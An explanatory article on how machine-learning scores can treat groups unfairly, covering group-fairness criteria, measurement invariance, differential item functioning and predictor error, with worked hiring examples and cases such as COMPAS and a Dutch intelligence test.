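# How measurement bias, omitted variables, irrelevant variables and proxies make machine-learning scores unfair

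## What a score is meant to measure, and four ways it can treat groups unfairly

A machine-learning score is a number that a statistical model computes for a person so that an organisation can rank them against others. Lenders use such scores to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to judge which defendants can safely await trial at home. The organisation wants to know something it cannot yet see, such as whether a borrower will repay, and estimates it from the facts it has. A score can be accurate overall and still be unfair to a group, for instance by ranking members of an ethnic minority below other people who are no better qualified. Psychologists who build tests have studied this problem since the 1960s, and computer scientists took it up in the 2010s, using largely the same mathematics.

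### From predictors to a score

Most such scores come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases with recorded predictors, written X, and outcomes, written Y. A learning algorithm looks for a function r(X) whose values are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. Least squares, a common method, minimises the sum of the squared differences between r(xᵢ) and yᵢ over all past cases i. With unlimited data, the best function under this rule is the conditional expectation, r(x) = E[Y ∣ X = x], the average outcome among people with the same predictor values. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fair machine learning, compares it to a lookup table. To make decisions, the organisation picks a cutoff and accepts everyone who scores above it. The right cutoff depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An employer who loses more by hiring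 a bad worker than by missing a good one should set it higher.

The algorithm fits Y, the variable in the file, which is rarely what the organisation cares about. Job ability, health need and creditworthiness are *constructs*, qualities that a score's makers want to capture but nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the known harms of unfair algorithms arise in the step from the construct to the variable recorded for it. They begin with height, which seems easy to measure. A ruler gives the true height plus a small error, and these errors average out over repeated measurements. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so the error is correlated with sex and averaging does not remove it.

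In their example from the British benefits system, Universal Credit took a claimant's monthly income to be the wages that reached their account within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. The payments were recorded correctly, but the system was wrong to treat wages received in that window as monthly income. Arrests are a similarly imperfect measure of crime, as medical spending is of medical need.

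### The running example

Suppose that an employer receives applications from two groups, A and B, and write G for an applicant's group. The employer wants to hire on job ability. In a statistical model a construct such as this appears as a *latent variable*, written θ, and here θ runs from 0 to 100. Every applicant takes a work-sample test, an exercise that reproduces a typical task from the job. Its result, X, uses the same scale, so that X would equal θ if the test had no error. For people hired in earlier years the employer also has supervisors' ratings, Y, again from 0 to 100. A model fitted to those past workers gives the score

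R = 20 + 0.6X.

An applicant with 70 points on the test gets a predicted rating of 62, and the employer hires everyone with a predicted rating of at least 62. Ability affects both the test result and the ratings, but the file has no column for it.

Four changes to this example each produce one of the four faults. In the first, the work sample runs on software that most A applicants know from school and most B applicants have never seen, so a B applicant scores 5 points below an equally able A applicant. This is *measurement bias*. It can also affect Y, if supervisors rate B workers below A workers who do the job just as well.

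Now suppose the test is sound, but the job also requires skill with clients, which the test does not measure. If B applicants have more of that skill on average, the model has an *omitted relevant variable* and predicts ratings that are too low for them.

The employer might instead add a predictor for whether the applicant played a team sport at school, which gives no information about ability beyond the test result. This is an *irrelevant variable*. If the model gives it weight, perhaps because some supervisors favour athletes, and A applicants played more sport, equally able people get different scores.

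The employer might instead delete group membership, G, from the file but keep the postcode. If the two groups live in different districts, the postcode can serve as a *proxy for a protected attribute*, and the model can score the groups differently without receiving G. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment.

### Why averages mislead

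An employer who suspects one of these faults will probably start by comparing the groups' average scores, but the comparison settles very little. Suppose A applicants average 55 on the test and B applicants average 50. Perhaps the unfamiliar software lowers every B applicant's score by 5 points. Or perhaps the test is accurate, and A applicants' average ability really is 55 and B applicants' 50 because A applicants have had better training. Both situations produce the same averages. In the second, the gap may well reflect an injustice, for example in schooling, but that injustice came before the test, and a better test would not remove it.

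Equal averages can also hide a bias. Suppose that only the strongest members of group B apply, so that B applicants average 55 in ability and A applicants 50. The software deducts 5 points from each B applicant's score, so both groups average 50 on the test. Yet an A applicant with an ability of 72 scores 72 and gets the job, while a B applicant with the same ability scores 67 and does not. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) quotes the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who argued in the 1970s that a judgment on fairness has to rest on the inferences people make from a test rather than on a comparison of two populations' mean scores.

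Equal hiring rates don't guarantee fairness either. *Classification* gives the hypothetical example of a company that selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, but hires at the same rate from both. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 40 of whom can do the job, and the company hires 20 from each. Careful selection might find 18 capable people in group A, while random selection would find about 8 in group B. The other 12 or so people hired from group B would fail at the job, and their poor ratings would become training data for the next model. This can happen unintentionally, because a company that has mostly hired from group A has more data on that group and may make better predictions about it for that reason alone.

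Some specialists would act on a large gap anyway. In *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) describe a diagnostic reading test that selects 80% to 90% of the students of color in a population for remedial teaching, but only 10% of the white students. They hold that a school should not use such a test, whatever its technical quality. Their objection is to the consequences of using the test, so it can hold even if the test measures reading equally well in both groups.

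### Four criteria for fairness between groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness. *Classification* reduces them to three, called independence, separation and sufficiency, and the older literature on tests adds a fourth, predictive invariance. To compare them, let D = 1 mean that the employer hires an applicant and D = 0 that it does not. For now, let Y be a yes-or-no outcome, with Y = 1 for a satisfactory rating. Each group again has 100 applicants. In group A, 50 would earn a satisfactory rating if hired, and the employer hires 40 of them along with 10 of the other 50. In group B, 20 would earn a satisfactory rating, and the employer hires 16 of them along with 16 of the other 80.

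| Quantity | In symbols | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate | P(D = 1 ∣ G) | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Negative predictive value | P(Y = 0 ∣ D = 0, G) | 40/50 = 80% | 64/68 = 94% |

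*Independence* requires that the score carry no information about group, R ⊥ G. For a hiring decision, this means equal hiring rates, P(D = 1 ∣ G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ G = B), which many papers call demographic parity. The employer fails this test. It also fails the looser "80 percent rule" from American discussions of discrimination law, because the ratio of its hiring rates is 32/50, or 0.64. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that independence can rule out even perfect prediction. An employer who hired all the good workers and no one else, 50 in group A and 20 in group B, would violate it.

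*Separation* requires independence among people with the same outcome, R ⊥ G ∣ Y. For a decision this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and here the employer passes. Hardt and colleagues call the condition equalized odds. They also define a weaker one, *equal opportunity*, which requires only equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 1, G = B).

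A good worker then has the same chance of being hired in either group, and the rule places no condition on the rest. (*Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), an article in the journal *Psychometrika*, attaches the name to equal false positive rates, which is a mistake.)

*Sufficiency* turns the condition around. Among people with the same score, the outcome must not depend on group, Y ⊥ G ∣ R, so that

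P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, G = B) for every score r.

For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency requires the positive and negative predictive values to match across groups. The employer's decisions fail this test, because 80% of hired A applicants turn out well but only 50% of hired B applicants do. Ordinary training often produces sufficiency without any fairness constraint. *Classification* reports that a standard model trained this way to predict income, using census data from California, Texas and Florida, gave probabilities close to the actual frequencies for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This happens because the ideal score, E[Y ∣ X], is correct on average in any subgroup that the predictors can identify. But it is correct about the recorded outcome, so if supervisors mark B workers down and the predictors reveal who belongs to B, a model can learn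 the prejudice exactly and still satisfy sufficiency.

*Predictive invariance* is the oldest of the four. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased for a subgroup if it makes consistent nonzero errors in predicting the outcome for that subgroup; a journal version, Cleary (1968), followed. An unbiased test in this sense has the same regression of outcome on score in every group:

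E[Y ∣ X = x, G = A] = E[Y ∣ X = x, G = B] for every x.

When the prediction lines are straight, predictive invariance requires the groups to share an intercept and a slope. If B workers who score 70 on the test go on to average 66 on the full 0–100 ratings, where the common line predicts 62, the line underpredicts their ratings by 4 points and the test is biased against them. Sufficiency is stricter for ratings like these, because it requires the groups to have the same distribution of outcomes at each score, while predictive invariance requires only the same average. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two conditions are equivalent.

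Cleary applied her definition to the SAT, the American college entrance test, by comparing scores with later grades at three racially integrated colleges. At the two in the east, she found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students. At the third, in the southwest, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so the test was slightly biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that larger studies later found the same overprediction, but they caution that the SAT may be biased and the grades even more so. Harsh grading of Black students would push their results below the line and make the test appear biased in their favour. Thorndike had already objected that such analyses assume a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased outcome measure. His objection also applies to separation and sufficiency, since both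 are defined by Y.

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a contested construct, and each formula for it as capturing a different understanding. Their main case is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues, who investigated it as journalists, showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, which violates separation. Northpointe, the developer, answered that defendants rated high risk reoffended at the same rate whatever their race, which satisfies sufficiency for that rating. An imperfect score cannot in general meet both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this is a dispute about values, and that its mathematical form hides it from the people it affects. They seem right about that. But both sides counted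 a new arrest as reoffending, so neither calculation could show whether arrests measure crime equally well in the two groups.

### From prediction to measurement

Test researchers had moved from the first kind of question to the second decades earlier. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, which brought public scrutiny to hiring and admissions tests, and for about ten years the debate was about prediction. After Cleary, Thorndike proposed that the number selected from each group be proportional to the number who would succeed. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and in 1976 Petersen and Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, a criterion that was named equalized odds forty years later. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, work on such criteria then nearly stopped.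 Looking back in 2001, Cole found the results disappointing because nobody had produced a generally accepted way to decide whether a test is fair. Researchers turned to individual test questions, or items, and in 1979 Scheuneman defined an item as unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Violations of this rule became known as *differential item functioning*. Machine-learning researchers reopened the debate on prediction from about 2011 and rediscovered several of the old criteria.

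The testing profession sets out its current position in the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its fairness chapter, the most heavily revised since the 1999 edition, treats fairness as "a fundamental validity issue". Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the scores. A fair test, as quoted by Rodriguez and Thurlow, "reflects the same construct(s) for all test takers", and its scores mean the same thing for everyone in the intended population. It does not help or hurt people through characteristics irrelevant to the construct, such as familiarity with a piece of software in the running example. Its makers consider the whole range of people who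 will take it, from the first design to the use of the scores.

Much of this concerns conduct that no formula captures, such as giving a candidate with poor eyesight a legible copy of the questions. But part of the demand that scores mean the same thing for everyone can be stated statistically. This is *measurement invariance*, which requires that among people with equal θ, the distribution of X does not depend on G. Unlike the four criteria above, it refers to ability itself and does not involve Y.

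## Measurement invariance: when a variable means the same thing in two groups

In symbols, a measure X is invariant across groups if

p(X ∣ θ, G) = p(X ∣ θ).

Wicherts and Dolan credit Mellenbergh with proposing this general definition in 1989 (*Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, 2010). It covers the whole distribution of scores, so people of equal ability must have the same average score and the same spread of scores, whatever their group.

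An employer cannot check this directly, because nobody can identify applicants with equal θ and compare their scores. Psychometricians, who specialize in psychological measurement, instead assume a model of how θ produces scores, fit it to several indicators at once, and compare the results between groups.

### The factor model and its parameters

For scores on a continuous scale, the usual choice is the linear factor model,

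X = τ_g + λ_g θ + ε_g,

where g stands for the group. It is a regression line whose predictor, θ, nobody has observed. The *intercept*, τ_g, is the expected score of a person with θ = 0. The *loading*, λ_g, is the number of points by which the expected score rises when θ rises by one. The *residual*, ε_g, averages zero and is unrelated to θ. It contains random error along with anything that affects only this indicator, such as a knack for one kind of exercise. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the measure is invariant when the intercept, the loading and the residual variance are all the same in both groups.

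To see how a difference in each parameter affects who passes, suppose that average ability is θ = 0 and that applicants pass with a score above 0. In group A, the intercept is 0, the loading is 1 and the residual has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5. An A applicant with θ = 0.25 has an expected score of 0.25 and fails only if the residual falls below −0.25, half an SD below its mean, so the chance of passing is about 0.69. If group B differs only in having an intercept of −0.5, an equally able B applicant has an expected score of −0.25, needs a residual above 0.25 to pass, and has about a 0.31 chance of doing so. The table adds two other versions of group B, each differing from A in one parameter.

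| Group | Chance of passing at θ = −0.25 | Chance of passing at θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A: intercept 0, loading 1, residual SD 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| B, with an intercept of −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| B, with a loading of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B, with a residual SD of 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A lower intercept takes the same number of points from every B applicant, as the unfamiliar software does in the running example. Psychometricians call this *uniform bias*. A lower loading makes the bias depend on ability. Here it helps below-average B applicants and hurts above-average ones. A larger residual variance doesn't change anyone's expected score but makes the test noisier, which at this cutoff has the same effect on pass rates as a lower loading.

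Researchers disagree about whether unequal residual variances are a fault in measurement. Lubke and Dolan (2003), in *Can unequal residual variances across groups mask differences in residual means*, list equal residual variances as a necessary condition of invariance, but note that researchers who skip this condition usually treat unequal variances as a difference in reliability. Sočan (2026) reports in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that the general view is that equal loadings and intercepts are enough in practice. That may be reasonable for comparing group averages, but it is harder to defend in hiring, where the able B applicant in the last row loses nine percentage points to noise alone. Meredith (1993) made a similar point about admissions.

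### Fitting the model to two groups

The standard procedure is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Suppose the employer splits the work sample into four exercises. A researcher specifies that all four measure ability, and a program finds the parameters that best reproduce the means, variances and covariances of the exercises in each group. The researcher then refits the model several times, each time forcing more parameters to be equal across groups. *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (Lai, Kwok and colleagues, 2017) describes the four usual levels.

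| Level | What the researcher newly holds equal | What this is meant to secure | Restrictions added with four exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which exercises measure which latent variable | The same structure in both groups | – |
| Metric | Loadings | The same unit | 3 |
| Scalar | Intercepts | The same zero point, so that average scores are comparable | 3 |
| Strict | Residual variances | The same distribution of scores at each θ | 4 |

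The metric step sets four loadings equal across the groups but adds only three restrictions overall, because the model can now also estimate how much ability varies in group B relative to group A. The scalar step likewise lets the model estimate the difference between the groups' average abilities.

Each restriction makes the model fit the data worse, and the researcher has to decide whether the loss is more than chance would produce. A likelihood-ratio test does this by comparing the rise in χ², a measure of misfit, with the number of added restrictions. In large samples, the test rejects invariance even when the difference between groups is trivial. Researchers therefore also look at the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for a perfect fit. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), a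 comparison of real survey answers with answers that language models simulated, uses the cutoffs that Chen suggested in 2007, under which a scale passes to the next level if the CFI changes by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA by no more than 0.015.

Such cutoffs are conventions, and a difference of 0.001 can decide whether a scale passes. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public support for military AI in nine countries, requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by only 0.002, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.015, so the scale failed at the scalar step. When the researchers separated lethal from non-lethal uses, requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.009, and they accepted scalar invariance as approximately true.

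The scalar step distinguishes a biased exercise from a real difference in ability. Under the model, the gap between the groups' average scores on exercise j is

gap_j = (τ_jA − τ_jB) + λ_j × (average θ in A − average θ in B).

Without bias, the first term is zero, so the gaps must be proportional to the loadings. If group A's average ability is 10 points higher than group B's and the loadings are 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the gaps should be 10, 8, 6 and 5 points. If the researcher instead finds gaps of 10, 8, 16 and 5, no single difference in ability can explain all four, and the natural explanation is that the third exercise has an intercept 10 points lower in group B.

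Wicherts and Dolan found this pattern in the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. In 2004 Te Nijenhuis and colleagues had concluded that the test had little bias against immigrant children, after checking the loadings, individual questions and prediction of school grades, but not the intercepts. Wicherts and Dolan reanalysed the scores of 196 seven-year-olds from the Dutch majority and 131 of Turkish or Moroccan descent. Equal loadings fitted the data well, but equal intercepts did not. On Verbal Meaning, a vocabulary subtest, the groups differed by 2.26 standard deviations, although its loading was lower than those of the two other subtests for the same ability. Learning Names, which uses names from Dutch fairy tales, and Storytelling also had lower intercepts in the minority group. Together, the three subtests lowered the minority children's IQ scores by about 7 points. The Dutch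 education ministry used IQ cutoffs, such as 70 or 85, to select children for special education, so an error of that size could send a child to the wrong school.

Researchers often omitted the intercept test. Wicherts reviewed 110 studies of invariance that psychology journals published in 2005 and found that only 27 tested intercepts. Of the 69 that claimed to establish invariance, only 16 could rule out intercept differences.

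A scale that fails a step may still be usable. The researcher can free the few parameters that cause the misfit and keep the others equal, which gives *partial invariance*. Wicherts and Dolan arrived at their 7 points by freeing the three intercepts, estimating the difference in ability from the remaining subtests, and comparing the gaps it implied with the actual ones. The estimate depends on their assumption that the remaining subtests were unbiased.

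### Anchor items and shared bias

The items that a researcher holds equal in order to put both groups on one scale are called *anchors*. The need for them follows from a short piece of algebra. Add a constant c to the θ of everyone in group B, and subtract λ_j c from B's intercept on every item j. The expected scores stay exactly as they were:

(τ_j − λ_j c) + λ_j (θ + c) = τ_j + λ_j θ.

No amount of data can distinguish the two versions, even though in one of them B is more able by c and has harder items. Knowing that one item is unbiased resolves the ambiguity, because that item's intercept must be the same in both groups, so c must be zero.

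If the anchor item is itself biased, the estimates of item bias and group ability will be wrong. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five items. On the true scale, the differences between B's intercepts and A's are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the last two items favour B. If a researcher uses the fifth item as the anchor, the estimated differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the estimate of B's average ability is 0.8 too high. Three sound items now appear biased against B and the most biased item appears sound, even though the model fits the data equally well.

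Researchers who do not know which items are sound can use a rule to choose the shift. One rule minimises the sum of the absolute differences, which in this example means taking the median difference as the zero point. The median of the five differences is 0, so the rule recovers the true scale. It would fail if three of the five items favoured B by a similar amount. Wallin and Huang review many such methods and find that each replaces the known anchor with another assumption about the pattern of bias, an assumption that the responses alone cannot justify.

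Equal loadings fix the unit of a scale but not its zero point, which must also be fixed before two groups' latent means can be compared. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses four anchor items to compare Black and white respondents in four American survey datasets. The loadings were generally equal, but the response thresholds, which act as intercepts for items with ordered answers, were not. The paper argues that equal loadings on the anchors are enough to compare the groups' latent means, but they can't by themselves show which group is more authoritarian.

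The same algebra means that researchers cannot detect a bias that all indicators share. Suppose all four of the employer's exercises have a loading of 1 and run on the unfamiliar software, which lowers B applicants' scores by 5 points on each. The model's estimate of B applicants' ability will be 5 points too low, yet the model will pass every step up to strict invariance. Testing more applicants would not reveal the bias. The employer would need evidence from outside the test, such as a trial in which some applicants practise on the software first, or an exercise on paper.

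The usual test for equal loadings cannot detect a difference between groups when every loading differs by the same factor. Klößner and Klopp (2017), in *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables*, simulated two groups of 500 people who answered six items, and set every loading in the second group to 4/7 of its value in the first. At the 5% level, the test rejected equal loadings in 57 of 1,000 runs, compared with 55 when the loadings really were equal. A model with equal loadings and a smaller spread of θ in the second group predicts exactly the same data, so the test can only establish that the loadings are proportional.

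Measurement invariance cannot be tested with a single indicator, because each group then has only one mean and one variance, and a difference between groups in either could come from θ or from the measure. Machine-learning datasets often contain only one indicator of a construct, such as an arrest record or a year's medical spending. A researcher who wants to test whether that indicator is invariant first has to find others of the same construct.

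### Differential item functioning

The linear model suits total scores better than single questions, which people get either right or wrong, but even for totals it is an approximation. *The formalization of fairness* (2013) warns that the sum of a subtest's items may not rise linearly with θ and may be a poor stand-in for it. The levels of invariance also guarantee less for items with a few ordered answers. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show that scalar invariance does not justify comparing average observed scores on these items, and that with yes-or-no items it does not even justify comparing latent means.

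Test developers therefore often examine items one at a time for *differential item functioning* (DIF), a difference between groups in the chance of a given response among people of equal θ. Item response theory, the family of models for such data, describes the chance p of a right answer through its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In a common version, the log odds for item j are

a_j θ + d_j in group A, and (a_j + γ_j) θ + d_j + δ_j in group B.

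The discrimination a_j corresponds to a loading and d_j to an intercept. If δ_j is nonzero and γ_j is zero, the item has *uniform DIF*, and the groups' log odds differ by the same amount at every level of ability. The gap in probability still varies with ability. With a = 1, d = 0 and δ = −0.69, applicants at θ = 0 answer correctly 50% of the time in A and 33% in B, while at θ = 2 the figures are 88% and 79%. If γ_j is nonzero, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and the item may favour A among strong applicants and B among weak ones.

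The Mantel–Haenszel method, which Holland and Thayer adapted from biostatistics in the 1980s, needs no such model. It matches people on their total score and compares the groups within each score level. Suppose 150 applicants from each group answer a question, and the employer sorts them into three bands by total score.

| Total score | A right | A wrong | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
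| Low | 16 | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 21 | 29 |
| High | 48 | 12 | 27 | 13 |

Overall, 63% of A applicants and 42% of B applicants answer correctly. Part of that gap arises because more A applicants are in the high band, which may reflect real ability. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio leaves this part out. With n for the number of people in a band, 100 in each case here, it is

α = Σ(A right × B wrong / n) ÷ Σ(A wrong × B right / n)
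= (7.20 + 8.70 + 6.24) ÷ (3.60 + 4.20 + 3.24)
= 22.14 ÷ 11.04 ≈ 2.01.

Among applicants with similar totals, the odds of a right answer are about twice as high in A as in B. An unbiased question would give a ratio near 1. Because the method averages over the bands, it can miss non-uniform DIF when the question favors A in some bands and B in others.

Logistic regression handles that case. It models the log odds of a right answer as

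β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG,

where S is the matching score and G is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. A nonzero β₃ indicates non-uniform DIF. If β₃ is zero, a nonzero β₂ indicates uniform DIF. Item-response methods go a step further and match people on an estimate of θ instead of a raw total. The researcher fits one model in which the item has the same parameters in both groups and another in which they may differ, and tests whether the second fits significantly better, with other items as anchors.

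When researchers match people on a total score, that total serves as the anchor. If many of its items are biased against B, a B applicant with the same total as an A applicant is probably more able, which makes the comparison misleading. Some researchers remove suspect items from the total and repeat the analysis until the set of items stops changing. This *purification* works only if the remaining items are unbiased. Bias in the total may help explain the RAKIT case, where Te Nijenhuis and colleagues had used the Mantel–Haenszel method and found only small effects. If every question in a vocabulary test is harder for children who speak another language at home, matching children on their totals hides most of the difference.

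#### Significance and size

A significance test answers whether a difference is likely to be due to chance, which depends heavily on the number of people. Suppose that 50,000 applicants from each group have the same total score, and that 50% in A and 49% in B answer a question correctly. The difference is highly significant (z ≈ 3.2), yet it affects one person in a hundred. Test developers therefore report a measure of size as well. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, describe the scale of the Educational Testing Service, which converts the odds ratio to

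Δ = −2.35 ln α.

An absolute value of Δ below 1 counts as negligible, from 1 to 1.5 as moderate, and from 1.5 upwards as large. If half of the A applicants at some level answer correctly, the difference becomes moderate when about 40% of B applicants at that level do, and large when about 35% do. The question in the table has Δ ≈ −1.64, which is large. The one-point gap among 100,000 people has Δ ≈ −0.09, which is negligible.

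These labels depend on the method. For logistic regression, researchers often measure size by how much the group terms add to R², the share of variation that the model explains. An increase of 0.10 is negligible by Zumbo and Thomas's 1997 cutoffs but large by Jodoin and Gierl's 2001 cutoffs. Cichrová and colleagues propose revised cutoffs because of such disagreements.

Even a large difference does not prove that an item is unfair. A mathematics question with difficult wording may be harder for people who are still learning the language. That is bias if the test should measure only mathematics, but in a reading test the same difference could be part of the construct. Wicherts and Dolan make the same point about intercepts. A low score on Verbal Meaning is biased as a measure of general ability, but it might accurately measure Dutch vocabulary.

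### From a biased measure to wrong decisions

An employer needs to know how many people a bias would cause it to misjudge. In the first example, the intercepts are 0 in A and −0.5 in B. If θ follows the same standard normal distribution in both groups, and everyone with θ above 0 is qualified, the test passes about 85% of qualified A applicants but only about 62% of qualified B applicants.

Millsap and Kwok (2004) worked out how to do this calculation for a whole test, and Lai and colleagues turned their method into a computer program. The method starts from the factor model's parameters in each group. If Z is the sum of the item scores, Z and the factor θ jointly follow a normal distribution in each group. The mean of Z is the sum of the intercepts plus the sum of the loadings times the group's average θ. Its variance is the square of the sum of the loadings times the variance of θ, plus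 the sum of the residual variances. The analyst then sets a cutoff on Z and a cutoff on θ so that both select the same share of the combined population. These cutoffs divide each group into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The analyst repeats the calculation with parameters that are equal in both groups, and the change in the error rates is the practical effect of the violation.

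The second calculation is necessary because error rates can differ without any bias. In Millsap and Kwok's example of strict invariance, a four-item test selects the top 25% of two equally large groups, and group A's average θ is half a standard deviation higher than group B's. Sensitivity, the share of qualified people whom the test selects, is 68% in A and 64% in B. Of the people selected, 71% are qualified in A but only 58% in B. Anyone who compared the groups directly would therefore attribute these differences to the test, when they come from the distribution of θ. This is an instance of a conflict between fairness criteria that has been proved in general.

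Lai and colleagues then change B's parameters. When three items have unequal intercepts, two of which differ substantially but in opposite directions, sensitivity in B falls only slightly, from 63.8% to 62.7%. When two loadings are also lower in B and one intercept differs by more, sensitivity falls to 52.9%. The number of biased items is evidently a poor guide to how much harm the bias does.

Lai and colleagues apply the method to four questions on positive mood from a depression questionnaire, using data that Zhang and colleagues collected from 4,903 older people in China and 1,903 in the Netherlands. On the item "good", the intercept was 1.54 in the Chinese sample and 0.68 in the Dutch one, on a scale where higher scores mean less positive mood. If a clinic used the four questions to select the 14% of people with the lowest mood, it would find 45.6% of the Dutch people who truly belonged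 in that group, compared with 60.9% if the scale were invariant. Among the Chinese, invariance would raise this share from 65.6% to 68.8%. Lai and colleagues present the example as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on the questionnaire. Of 79 empirical studies of invariance that cited Millsap and Kwok, only one had carried out this kind of analysis on real data.

Decision-makers also see a score and have to infer θ from it, whereas invariance concerns the opposite direction, from θ to the score. Sočan shows that even when loadings and intercepts are equal, two people with the same total can have different expected values of θ. If the test is equally reliable in both groups, the difference is

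(average θ in B − average θ in A) × (1 − ω),

where ω is the reliability of the total. In Millsap and Kwok's strictly invariant example, ω is 0.6, so a B member's expected θ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 lower than that of an A member with the same total. A more reliable test reduces the gap, and it disappears if the groups have the same average.

### Variables that nobody measured

An employer can rarely list, let alone record, everything that might distort a test, such as differences in applicants' typing speed, sleep, anxiety or practice. Earlier work had established that if strict invariance holds across groups, the means and variances of the scores at a given θ almost certainly do not depend on group. In *Weak measurement invariance with respect to unmeasured variables*, Lubke, Dolan and colleagues (2003) extend this result to other potentially biasing variables, W, provided that W is statistically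 related to group membership, to the construct, or to both. If strict invariance holds, a researcher who knows enough about these relationships can rule out W as a source of bias between the groups without measuring it.

Suppose that W is the number of hours an applicant has spent with the software, and that each hour adds one point to the result of an exercise. If A applicants average 10 hours and B applicants of equal ability average 5, the exercise's intercept is 5 points lower in B. If hours vary more in B, so does the residual. If abler applicants have practised more in A but not in B, the loadings differ. Each difference violates strict invariance, so a large enough study that finds none of them is evidence against a bias from practice, even though nobody recorded the hours. If hours have the same average in both groups but vary more in B, only the residual variances differ, which is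 another reason to test them.

The inference holds only if practice affects some exercises more than others, relative to their loadings. If all four exercises run on the same software, have equal loadings and benefit equally from an hour of practice, B's missing practice appears in the model as lower ability, and the exercises can pass the strict test despite the bias.

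## Errors and bias in the predictors

Suppose the employer has a perfect record of how well past workers did the job, so that Y equals θ. Errors in the test can still make the score unfair. Random error, such as from a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess, averages zero in both groups. Systematic bias, such as from the unfamiliar software, shifts one group's results in one direction. If B's average ability is lower than A's, telling the model which group each applicant belongs to makes random error more harmful to able B applicants, but it removes a systematic bias against them.

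### Random error and the group average

Write an applicant's test result as X = θ + u, where u is random error. Within each group, ability has variance σ² and the error has variance σ_u², so the test's reliability is ρ = σ²/(σ² + σ_u²). To predict θ from X within group g, least squares fits a line with slope Cov(θ, X)/Var(X). Because u is unrelated to θ, the covariance is σ² and the slope is ρ. The line passes through the group's averages, and both θ and X average μ_g, so

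E[θ ∣ X, g] = μ_g + ρ(X − μ_g) = (1 − ρ)μ_g + ρX.

The formula is exact if ability and error follow normal distributions. It moves each person's result toward their group's average, and moves it further when the test is noisier.

Suppose the test's reliability is 0.8, and ability averages 0 in group A and −1 in group B, with a variance of 1 in each. One applicant from each group scores 0. The A applicant's expected ability is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0, and the B applicant's is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2. A score of 0 is well above average in group B, so on average it owes more to good luck there. Sočan described this gap, which arises even though the test satisfies strict invariance.

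A model that receives G deducts 0.2 points from every B applicant's predicted ability. If the employer hires everyone with a predicted ability above 0, an A applicant needs a test result above 0 and a B applicant needs one above 0.25. A Stanford AI Lab blog post derives the general cutoff, −μ_g σ_u²/σ². A *blind* model, which does not receive G, fits one line to everyone. If the groups are the same size, the line is −0.083 + 0.833X, and the cutoff is 0.1 for all applicants.

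| Quantity | A, model with G | B, model with G | A, blind model | B, blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result needed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a job at θ = 0.25 | 69% | 50% | 62% | 62% |
| Share of qualified applicants (θ > 0) who get a job | 85% | 64% | 81% | 73% |
| Average prediction minus average ability | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

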